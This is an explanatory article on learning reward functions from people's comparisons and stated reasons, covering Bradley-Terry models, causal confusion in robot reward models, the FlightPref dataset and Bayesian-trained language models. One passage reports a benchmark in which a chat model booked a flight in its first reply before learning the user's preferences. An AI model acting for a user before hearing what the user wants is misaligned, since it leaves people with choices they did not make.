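# Learning reward functions from people's descriptions of their preferences

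## What a choice between two options reveals, and what a reason adds

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or say. It aims to learn a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes better. Few people could write such a rule down, so researchers usually collect comparisons, each recording which of two options a person preferred. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that comparisons cost less to gather than expert demonstrations or language. Engineers now use them to train both robots and language models. A comparison doesn't record why the person chose as they did, so a smaller line of research also asks people for their reasons, in their own words, and tries to use the answers for training.

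### One choice, several explanations

A traveller is choosing between two flights. Flight A is with JetBlue, costs $400 and has no stops. Flight B is with American, costs $200 and has one stop. She books A.

Airline, price and number of stops are features, meaning measurable properties of an option. The simplest reward function over features is a linear one. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a flight is the sum of the weights times the feature values:

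R(flight) = w₁ × (1 if JetBlue, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (price in hundreds of dollars) + w₃ × (number of stops)

Here are four linear reward functions, invented for illustration, that all put A above B.

| The traveller... | Weight on JetBlue | Weight per $100 | Weight per stop | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is loyal to JetBlue | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| hates stops | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
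| likes expensive flights | 0 | +1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| likes JetBlue, dislikes stops and high prices | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If these four people were next offered a $200 JetBlue flight with one stop and a $400 nonstop American flight, the first and last would take JetBlue and the other two would take American. A system that knew only our traveller's one earlier choice would have to guess which flight to book for her.

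More careful statistics would not help. The usual tool for learning from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For the JetBlue loyalist, this is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is about 0.88. Under the model, she mistakenly picks the flight she likes less about 12% of the time. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. But the formula depends only on the difference in reward, which is 2 in every row of the table, so all four reward functions give her choice the same 88% probability. Someone who gave each function a 25% chance before seeing her choice should still give each 25% afterwards.

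A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit central to its case for asking people for reasons. The label carries less than one bit when the answer is predictable. If the system already expects A with 88% probability, the answer carries about half a bit on average.

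Linearity is itself a convenient assumption. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preferences about bounciness, colour or size. No set of weights on those features describes that person's reasons, though some set may well reproduce their choices.

### When the wrong feature fits

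Enough choices between flights would distinguish the four travellers if airline, price and stops varied independently. But features in real data tend to be correlated. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In every comparison in its training data, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model (a learned estimate of the reward function) can fit these comparisons perfectly by using colour, but it may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. This is causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies preferred options but is not why people prefer them.

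In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage this does. They used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward function and labeled up to 52,326 comparisons with that function, so the data contained no human error. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward. They also trained a second robot on the true reward as a baseline.

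| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High speed had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the training data, and spinning fast took the robot into situations that the comparisons had never covered. The reward model gave the spinning robot a score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the robot that reached the target. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons very accurately and still lead to bad behaviour when optimised. Accuracy also did not reliably rank the models, since some with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

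Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% at feeding, but only from zero to 1.3% at scratching. Causal confusion was mostly absent from another task, in which a robot runs and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward learned for that task was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The risk of causal confusion seems to grow with the number of features that could explain the same choices.

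When Tien and colleagues deleted the irrelevant features from the reaching task, performance improved drastically, and they suggest asking people which features matter wherever possible. That would not have been enough in the feeding task. Nearly every training example approached the patient from the front, so the robot learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth, and it kept moving past the mouth and behind the head. A person who said "because the spoon got closer" would have correctly named distance to the mouth as the relevant feature, but this would not have corrected the error.

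### Four kinds of sentence

Suppose the traveller says, "Book the JetBlue one." This instruction specifies an action, booking one of the flights on the screen. Taken literally, it is useless tomorrow, when JetBlue may offer three flights or none.

"I dislike stops" describes her reward function. It fixes the sign of one weight and applies to flights she has never seen. It rules out two of the four reward functions in the first table, those of the JetBlue loyalist and the lover of expensive flights.

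"I took A because it has no stops" is a stated reason, which papers also call a rationale. It accompanies a comparison and names the difference that led to her choice. Taken literally, it rules out the same two reward functions, though it is less certain how far the reason applies, since she was talking about one pair of flights. The two remaining functions still predict different choices for her next trip.

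A critique is a written assessment of the strengths and faults of one or more model responses. If she had asked a language model to plan the journey, she might have written, "The connections work, but the plan ignores my budget." A person can write a critique without choosing between two options, and the critique can list five faults without showing which mattered most.

Whether an instruction or a description is worth more depends on how long the system will act alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked this out in a game about picking mushrooms, in which each colour and pattern has a hidden value. A guide who knows the values sends one message to a tourist, who then visits H patches of mushrooms. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The message is worth

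(1/H) × (reward in the visible patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in unseen patches)

With H = 1, only the visible patch counts, so nothing the guide says can be better than an instruction to take the best mushroom there. As H grows, the second term dominates. A simulated guide with a long enough horizon described the value of green mushrooms, which was irrelevant to the visible patch but mattered most for later patches.

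People behaved much as the formula predicts. The experiment kept 99 participants, who sent 2,772 messages. They favoured instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions when there were more, and 96 of the 99 used both. However, they picked their messages from drop-down menus, so the experiment tested what people choose to convey, not how well a system would handle their own wording.

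### The words a speaker did not choose

The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers cooperate in conversation by trying to be relevant and to give as much information as the listener needs. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob infers that she left some. Her sentence would still be literally true if she had eaten them all, but then "all" would have been more informative. Working out what speakers mean by considering why they chose their words over others is called pragmatic inference.

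The same step works for reward functions. For each candidate, the system computes how likely a person with that reward function would be to use the words it received, then gives more weight to the candidates that make those words likely. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) apply this to a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one. Her wording is evidence that the airline mattered to her. They note that she may still prefer cheap flights when all else is equal, like the traveller in the last row of the first table.

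In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player, who alone could see what each shape was worth, sent free-text chat messages after every round. Some messages praised or criticised ("Keep it up excellent"), some said what the first player should have done ("Top left would have been better") and some described the rewards ("I think Yellow is bad"). Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of the rewards in 34% and comments on what the player should have done in only 6%.

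The researchers then had artificial learners take the first player's role. A literal learner used only what the messages stated. A pragmatic learner added two rules. It treated a feature mentioned without any sentiment as good, so "pink circles" meant that pink circles are good, and it lowered the weight of every feature the teacher left out. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the pragmatic one 42.8% and human players 44.3%, though the humans had the advantage of seeing their running score. In a separate test of each message type, the two rules helped most with descriptions.

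In the mushroom game, the gains from pragmatic inference came mainly from instructions instead. The two findings are reasonably consistent, since a mushroom description stated a feature's value outright and left little to infer, whereas a chat message about yellow shapes left the value of blue ones to be inferred by some rule. The rule that unmentioned features are unimportant is risky. With three colours and three shapes, a teacher can cover most of what matters in a message or two, but a traveller with views on legroom, departure times and layovers will not list them all each time she books. Peng and colleagues nonetheless use the same rule to generate extra training comparisons.

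Any such inference also depends on what the system assumes about the speaker. In the mushroom experiment, learners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than one that estimated the horizon from the type of message, because a guide might mean "take this one, here" or "this kind is good everywhere," and the learner should interpret these differently.

### From commands to reasons

Early systems that took language as input translated a command into a fixed sequence of actions, which fails when the surroundings change. In *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) proposed translating the command into a reward function instead and letting the robot plan its own actions. The training data paired commands with demonstrations of how to carry them out. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015)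 showed that what their system had learned carried over to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-designed symbols of that work with a neural network that processes images. For the command "go to the fruit bowl", a fruit-bowl detector can serve as the reward function in any house, even though the steps and turns needed to get there differ. In simulated homes, the learned rewards carried over to houses outside the training set, while a system that mapped language directly to actions did poorly. However, the robot has to learn a new route in each new house, which may take too long or be unsafe. Lin and colleagues object instead that both projects derive the reward from the demonstrated actions, so the words contribute nothing beyond the action they point to. That is fine for "go to the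 red door", but it wastes information in a remark like "the JetBlue flight".

Reward-learning researchers began asking people "why?" as a follow-up to comparisons. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways for a car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which of seven features was most responsible for their choice. Naming a feature can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for the comparison. In their model, a person is more likely to name a feature the more weight it has and the more the two options differ on it. The model has the same exponential form as Bradley-Terry.

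Suppose the reason a traveller gives depends on the size of each feature's contribution to the gap between flights A and B, with the noise level set to 1. Of the four travellers, the one who hates stops then names stops 79% of the time. The JetBlue loyalist and the lover of expensive flights each do so 11% of the time, and the traveller with mixed motives does so 9% of the time, because JetBlue and price both matter more to her. If the four reward functions start at 25% each, the choice of flight leaves the probability of the one that penalises stops at 25%, and the answer "stops" raises it to 72%.

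The method did well in a small study with real people. Ten students each answered 20 plain questions and 20 combined ones, and in new traffic situations they chose the driving learned from the combined questions 74% of the time. Each combined question asks for two answers, however, so the two methods did not take equal effort. In a pilot, people also made fewer mistakes in comparing trajectories when they were asked about features as well. This may be partly because the algorithm picked pairs of trajectories that differed on only a few features. The method also needs a list of features that designers draw up in advance and can explain to the person answering. A passenger cannot report a problem with the car's driving that falls outside the seven listed features.

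## Inferring preferences from what people say when booking flights

Unlike the students in the driving study, who named a feature because the researchers asked them to, travellers reveal similar information unprompted by choosing one of the several ways they could usually describe a flight. Lin and colleagues built a dataset and a model for inferring preferences from that choice of words. The hard part is deciding how much a traveller's wording reveals about which flights to book next time.

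### The FlightPref game

The FlightPref dataset comes from a two-player game. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. One player is a customer, and the other is an assistant who books flights for the customer's business meetings. Every flight has eight features, including carrier, price, number of stops and arrival time. At the start of a game, the software randomly gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and only the customer sees these weights. Together they define a linear reward function, like those of the four travellers above. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sets of weights.

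In the first round, two players, a customer and an assistant, see three flights, and the customer types a description of the best one. Each later round brings three new flights, and the assistant can either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking adds 25 points, a wrong one subtracts 100, and asking for another description subtracts 20. The players share the score, and every 25 points earns them a $0.20 bonus. A guess has a positive expected score only if the assistant is more than 80% sure of it, so the customer benefits from giving information in the first round that will still be useful in later ones.

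Each pair played six games of six rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games, or about three per game. Some messages, like "i like the flight that is $64", do little more than identify one flight. Others, like "anything but american", express a lasting dislike but may leave two flights to choose from in the current round. Many fall somewhere in between. For example, "one stop that is short" is enough to identify a flight on the screen, and it also reveals some of the customer's preferences. Even customers who tried to list all their preferences didn't specify the trade-offs between them. One preferred Delta "if affordable", without indicating how much more they would pay for a Delta flight.

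### A listener with a model of the speaker

Lin and colleagues' model takes the assistant's role. They call it a listener, and it works backwards from a second model, the speaker, which gives the probability that a customer with certain weights would type a certain message. The step backwards is Bayes' rule:

P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) × P(θ)

Here θ is a set of weights, u is the message, and M is the set of three flights on the screen. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for each θ and then rescales the results to sum to one. All sets of weights start out equally likely. After each message, the updated probabilities become the starting point for the next.

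The speaker is a mixture of two kinds of speech:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The number α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, lies between 0 and 1. A speaker with α = 1 wants only to get the right flight booked now. A speaker with α = 0 describes their general preferences and ignores the flights on the screen, so M does not appear in the second term.

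To compute the action term, the model finds the best flight on the screen for a customer with weights θ. It then asks which messages would lead an assistant to that flight:

P_action(u | θ, M) ∝ P_base(best flight under θ | u, M)

P_base comes from the base listener, an ordinary instruction-following network that reads the message with the language model BERT and gives each of the three flights a probability. The action term gives a message a high probability if it singles out the right flight and a low one if it fits all three. The general form of the model also allows for customers who ask for a flight that isn't their best, much as Bradley-Terry allows for mistaken choices. Lin and colleagues turned this feature off because customers in the game mostly asked for the best flight.

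The reward term comes from a base speaker, a network that scores how well a message fits a set of weights. A message like "i like the flight that is $64" reveals almost nothing about a person's weights, and a network trained to predict such messages from weights will mostly learn noise. The researchers therefore assumed that each training message describes either a flight or a set of weights, and let the training procedure estimate which. Messages that seemed to describe weights counted for more. The researchers also made decoy messages by replacing one airline's name with another, so that the network had to learn that "jetblue" and "delta" mean different things.

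The probability of a message can only be defined relative to a list of other messages the customer might have typed. For this list, Lin and colleagues used the short messages without digits from the training data. The list makes pragmatic inference possible because it contains what the customer could have said but didn't.

### One remark, worked through

Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive flight on the screen. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the customer either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, with a 50% probability of each before they speak, and can say only "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The probabilities below are invented.

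Both customers want the same flight, and either phrase picks it out. The action term therefore gives "the JetBlue flight" a probability of 0.5 for both of them. The reward term gives it 0.9 for the customer who likes JetBlue and 0.1 for the one who likes expensive flights. With α = 0.5, the speaker model gives

- likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7
- likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

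Since the two customers started out equally likely, the probability of "likes JetBlue" is now 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. With α = 1 it stays at 0.5, and with α = 0 it rises to 0.9.

In the next round, JetBlue has the cheapest flight and another airline has the most expensive. The customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" again. A customer who likes expensive flights would now want the other flight, so the action term is 1 for a customer who likes JetBlue and 0 for one who likes expensive flights. The reward term is unchanged.

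| α | Probability of "likes JetBlue" after one remark | After two remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (action term only) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (both terms) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0 (reward term only) | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A listener that uses only the reward term learns a good deal immediately, whereas one that uses only the action term learns nothing until the flights on the screen distinguish between the two explanations, and then learns everything at once.

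The reward term's early lead depends on the customer having meant something general. Suppose she actually likes expensive flights and typed "the JetBlue flight" only because that was the quickest way to identify it. The listener with α = 0 then assigns 90% probability to the wrong preference. After she asks for "the expensive flight" in the second round, that probability falls only to 50%, whereas it falls to 11% for the listener with α = 0.5 and to zero, which is correct, for the listener with α = 1. The mixture is therefore less confident at first but recovers more quickly from a wrong inference.

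Lin and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with the message "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The customer may like JetBlue in general, or may just want a good flight that happens to be the only JetBlue one. A listener that always assumes the general reading will over-generalise, applying feedback outside the situations the speaker had in mind. They handled this ambiguity crudely, by fixing α at 0.5 for every customer and message.

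### How much the words added

The researchers tested the model on the customers' messages from 91 games it had not trained on. After each message, they averaged the weights under the model's current probabilities and used the result to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. Held-out accuracy is the share of sets in which that flight is also the best one under the true weights. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

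| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action term only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward term only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both terms (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever single term does better in each round | 62.9% |
| Knows 1 random weight exactly | 43.0% |
| Knows 2 random weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows 3 random weights exactly | 60.2% |
| Knows 4 random weights exactly | 64.7% |

For comparison, the last four rows show what a system would score if it were given a few of the eight weights and had no information about the rest. The combined model did slightly worse than a system given three. Customers tended to mention the features they had the most extreme weights on, and those weights are more useful than three picked at random, so the result doesn't mean the model had worked out three weights.

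The paper's introduction reports a 12% relative improvement, from 52.8% to 59.1%, over a model that represents the earlier work of MacGlashan, Fu and their colleagues. The relative improvement over using the reward term alone is about 2%. This 1.3-point difference passed a significance test on matched games, but it is small. Most of the gain came from treating the words as evidence about preferences.

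Modelling what else the customer might have typed also seems to have mattered more than adding actions. Lin and colleagues tried two versions that skipped this step and predicted weights directly from the message. These scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

The 62.9% in the fourth row comes from a system that uses, in each round, whichever of the two terms gives the better held-out accuracy, which nobody could know without the customer's true weights. It does show that telling the two kinds of message apart could have raised accuracy by at least 3.8 points over a fixed α of 0.5.

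It's not obvious how a system would learn which messages suit which term. After the message "the cheaper the better", the action term was 37 points more accurate than the reward term. After a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american", the reward term was 52 points more accurate. The long message fits the theory because it is full of general preferences. But "the cheaper the better" is also worded as a general preference. It covers only one feature, while the flight it points to carries some information about all eight. In another example, the customer's words were informative about price and stops, and the flight she wanted suggested that she liked late arrivals, which she hadn't mentioned.

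This also explains how the value of each source changed over a game. Early on, words were more informative, because one booking is consistent with many sets of weights, while one remark usually reveals the strongest preference. Later, customers tended to repeat themselves, but each new flight still added information about every feature. The combined model beat the action term alone at every stage, but its advantage over the reward term alone was statistically significant only after five or more messages. The explanation of why actions help late in the game is sensible, but it rests on very little data, with fewer than 25 samples at five messages and fewer than 25 at six.

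Actions might have helped more if the model had been better at identifying them. The base listener picked the right flight only 74% of the time, and each mistake fed a false choice into the estimate. When the researchers skipped the rounds it got wrong, the combined model's lead over the reward term after six messages grew from 2 points to 6. They point out that a booking site could avoid the problem by letting customers click on the flight as well as describe it, so that the system wouldn't have to guess the choice from their words.

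### Preferences on loan

The customers in FlightPref pretended to have preferences that were given to them as eight numbers on a screen. A real traveller has to work out what she wants before she can describe it, and may get it wrong. Customers were also told to hope that the assistant would eventually book flights without their help, and the scoring rewarded them when it did. The instruction and the scoring probably both encouraged customers to describe their preferences in general terms. Someone who wants one ticket to Denver and doesn't expect to use the assistant again has little reason to explain her views on layovers, so the reward term would be less useful for her than it was in this game.

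The random weights in FlightPref are also unrealistic because they make liking high prices as common as liking low ones, so a listener always learns something from a remark about price. Lin and colleagues suggest that future work should incorporate common preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights.

The 91 test games were the highest-scoring of the 813. The researchers picked them because the two players had communicated well. That is a reasonable way to get clean data, but it means the model's accuracy was measured only on clear speakers. It is unclear how well the model would do with customers whose human partners misunderstood them, and those customers arguably need a better assistant most.

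None of this invalidates the main result, which compares models on the same messages, but the exact percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for a real booking service. FlightPref has been more useful as a testbed, and other researchers have since used it to create additional training comparisons from what customers wrote.

### Language models that see only the choices

Lin and colleagues wrote the Bayesian part of their system by hand and used neural networks only to connect words with flights and weights. Modern chat models can read the flights and hold the conversation by themselves. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can also do the inference, using a simplified version of the flight game. Their simulated customers never describe a flight or explain anything, and the assistant sees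 only which flight each one chose.

Each flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A customer's weight on each feature is one of the same five values as in FlightPref, which gives 624 possible customers after excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the customer then reveals the right answer. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

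The Bayesian Assistant, a program written for comparison, starts with all 624 reward functions equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every function that would have led to a different choice, and it recommends flights using the average of those that remain.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
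| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human players | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models barely improved after the first round. Instructing Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to reason step by step made no real difference, and neither did giving it 30 rounds instead of five. The Bayesian Assistant's 81% is not comparable with the 59.1% from FlightPref, because the Bayesian Assistant had to learn four weights instead of eight and saw the choices directly, whereas Lin and colleagues' model had to infer them from messages.

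In one follow-up experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a written summary of the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the customer's preferences and asked it to recommend flights. The summary raised its accuracy only from 37% to 38%. They also asked Gemma to rate the customer's preference on each feature and let ordinary code pick a flight from the ratings. With this method, the summary raised accuracy from 48% to 62%. So Gemma extracted at least some of the information in the summary but could not turn it into better recommendations. A program had written the summary in a fixed format, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Gemma would interpret a real customer's remarks. It does support an approach like Lin and colleagues', in which a language model interprets the words and a simple calculation picks the flight.

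Training helped a great deal. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, and another on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in early rounds. The second copy did better by 15 points. The researchers hypothesized that imitating a good guesser teaches a model to stay uncertain and to update. In the first round, the conversation doesn't contain enough information to work out the right answer, so a model trained on right answers partly learns to guess confidently without evidence. The same pattern appeared with two other small models, and the trained models also improved at recommending hotels and products.

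Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the same trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The customers again supplied only choices. The Bayesian-trained Gemma recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. The researchers fitted linear decoders to the models' internal activations and found estimates of the customer's preferences in both copies, mostly from the middle layers onwards. The Bayesian-trained copy's estimates were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. The copy trained on correct answers also used its estimates less effectively. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained copy's estimates into it improved its recommendations, but not to the Bayesian-trained copy's level.

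Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then pick flights from five sets of three. With these people, models without special training did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain this result by noting that such models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption works for most travellers but fails for the unusual ones, who are the people a personal assistant has to learn about. All the assistants, including the Bayesian one, did worse with people than with simulated customers, because people's choices did not always match their own ratings.

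All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the ones the researchers trained had at most 9 billion parameters. The results show that inferring preferences from choices is a separate skill that fluent models can lack, but not whether the largest models of late 2026 still lack it.

### Language models that also get words

Other recent projects let customers speak, though in forms more convenient than the offhand messages of FlightPref. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted FlightPref's eight-feature task for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The customer supplies five past choices, and the assistant may then ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions before it predicts the next one. The problem is when to ask. Their method estimates how much a question would improve the final decision and subtracts the cost of bothering the customer:

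net value of a question = expected reward after the answer − expected reward now − cost of asking

The listener that gave a 70% probability to its customer liking JetBlue and 30% to the customer liking expensive flights can book the next flight or ask a question first. Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the next screen has a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive American one, booking JetBlue without asking is worth 0.7 on average. A question that reveals which preference the customer has raises this to 1, so it is worth asking if it inconveniences the customer by less than 0.3. If JetBlue is again the most expensive, the same flight is best under both explanations and the question is worth nothing. If a correct booking were worth 10, the question on the first screen would be worth 3.

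In Dong and colleagues' system, the language model estimates the customer's likely preferences and answers, so the calculation is only as accurate as those estimates. Across flights, shopping and two guessing games, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Closed questions also avoid most of the ambiguity that α was meant to handle, because a customer who answers "yes" to "Do you generally prefer JetBlue?" is clearly stating a general preference.

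Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, relied only on written descriptions. A person wrote what they wanted from a trip, and Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then searched up to 903 real flight itineraries for the best match. The descriptions are general and fairly complete. One includes "I prefer a direct flight. I have no preference for airline." Because of the second sentence, the system doesn't have to guess whether the person cares which airline they fly.

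Jovine and colleagues compared two ways of using the description. In the first, the language model converts it into a weight for each numerical feature, checks the highest-scoring flight, and revises the weights if that flight seems wrong. In the second, a tournament, the model picks the best flights from random batches and then chooses among them, without using weights. The weighting method did best when a linear reward function fit the person's own ranking of the flights well, and the tournament was more reliable otherwise.

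That result is relevant to FlightPref, where every customer's reward function was linear by design. Jovine and colleagues measured how well randomly chosen linear functions agreed with each person's ranking, and a low score means that linear methods will struggle. One flight scenario scored 0.326, but the other two scored 0.003 and 0.005. Three scenarios are far too few to generalise from, but they suggest that some real travellers' preferences are much harder to capture with eight weights than those of FlightPref's customers.

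Newer models sometimes make the more basic mistake of booking before the customer has said anything useful. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated users who state their preferences over the course of a conversation. In one task, 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison found the best flight from New York to Los Angeles in a neutral version of the conversation. The exception, GPT-5.5, recorded a $280 Southwest flight in its first reply, calling it the cheapest plausible option, and could not change the booking afterwards. Across 67 travel conversations, it recorded a flight in its first reply 19 times, and only three of those flights were the best available.

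## Turning a stated reason into extra training comparisons

Lin and colleagues had to model how customers talk before their system could learn from what those customers typed. Peng and colleagues instead convert people's reasons into additional comparisons, which an ordinary reward model can already learn from. A person first compares two options overall, then on each feature. The person also describes which features mattered, and the system uses that description to generate pairs of options that nobody saw.

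### One comparison per feature

The main test of the method is a mushroom-foraging game adapted from one used by Sumers and colleagues. In an ordinary query, the forager picks mushroom A or mushroom B. Peng and colleagues add one question per feature, such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" With six features, each pair of mushrooms yields seven answers instead of one.

A reward model can learn from these answers only if it gives each feature a reward of its own. A linear reward function does this, so the researchers apply the Bradley-Terry formula to one feature at a time:

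P(A's value of feature j preferred to B's) = exp(Rⱼ(A)) / (exp(Rⱼ(A)) + exp(Rⱼ(B)))

Here Rⱼ(A) is the reward that A earns from feature j alone. Training minimises a loss, which is a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the recorded answers. The full loss mixes the two kinds of comparison:

total loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole options + β × loss on single features

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training on comparisons, while setting β = 1 leaves out which option the person actually chose. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best. It makes sense to use both halves, because an answer about a single feature reveals which value the person likes better but little about how much of one feature they would give up for another. Choices between whole options contain information about those trade-offs.

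The method's notation allows a person to be indifferent between two mushrooms but not between two values of one feature. Someone who cares only about smell can't honestly answer the questions about texture, colour, shape, height and weight. If they have to answer anyway, the training data will contain preferences they don't have.

### Swapping what the person left out

A person's description of their preference identifies the features that mattered to their choice. Peng and colleagues assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant. They did not ask people to list the irrelevant features as well, because the question would be redundant and the list could be long.

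The assumption lets the system manufacture new data, a technique known here as swap augmentation. It works as follows:

1. The system writes a feature mask, a list with a one for each feature the person mentioned and a zero for each feature they did not.
2. It lists every combination of the features marked zero.
3. For each combination, it copies the two options and exchanges their values on those features.
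4. It adds the new pair to the training data with the original label.

In the researchers' example, each option has only two features. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that the first feature, which might be how poisonous a mushroom is, was the one that mattered. The mask is (1, 0), so the system swaps the second values and records that (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

To see the new pair's effect, suppose a linear reward model has already learned a weight of −0.1 for poison and is now learning a weight for the second feature. The table shows each label's probability under the Bradley-Terry formula.

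| Weight on second feature | (0, 1) over (10, 2) | (0, 2) over (10, 1) | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

With only the original comparison, the model does better with a weight of −1 on the second feature than with zero, because the preferred mushroom happens to have a lower value for that feature. Adding the swapped pair removes this accidental correlation between the feature and the person's choice, so zero becomes the best weight without any change to the training procedure.

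The same step would help the robot that saw only large red boxes and small blue ones. If the person explains that they chose the large red box for its size, swapping the colours creates a new comparison in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. The original data contained no such comparison, and a reward model that relies on colour gets it wrong.

### How many pairs one sentence can add

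Swapping a feature's values between the two options creates a new pair only if those values differ. If the options differ on k features that the reason doesn't mention, each feature's values can be swapped or left in place, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. One of these is the original pair, so a single reason can add as many as 2ᵏ − 1 comparisons. That is 3 when k is 2 and 127 when k is 7.

For example, the traveller booked a $400 nonstop JetBlue flight instead of a $200 American flight with one stop, saying she chose it because it had no stops. She didn't mention airline or price, which also differ between the flights, so k is 2 and the system adds three comparisons.

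| Preferred flight | Rejected flight | Which of the four travellers would choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| American, $400, no stops | JetBlue, $200, one stop | The JetBlue loyalist and the traveller with mixed motives |
| JetBlue, $200, no stops | American, $400, one stop | The lover of expensive flights |
| American, $200, no stops | JetBlue, $400, one stop | The JetBlue loyalist and the lover of expensive flights |

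The traveller with mixed motives is indifferent in the last row. Only the one who hates stops would clearly make all three choices.

If the four reward functions start at 25% each and the system treats the three labels as choices she actually made, the probability that she simply hates stops rises to 95%. Basu and colleagues' approach, which allows that she might also have cared about something else, raised it to only 72%. Swap augmentation gives the higher probability because it treats her silence about airline and price as indifference and counts one remark as three observations. If she is the traveller with mixed motives, the first label in the table is wrong.

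### Irrelevant here or irrelevant always

A person who doesn't mention price might mean that price never matters to them, or only that it didn't matter in this case. Peng and colleagues point out that each reading leads to a different algorithm. If an unmentioned feature is always irrelevant, the system can give it any possible value in either option. If it is irrelevant just in this case, the system should use only the values the person saw.

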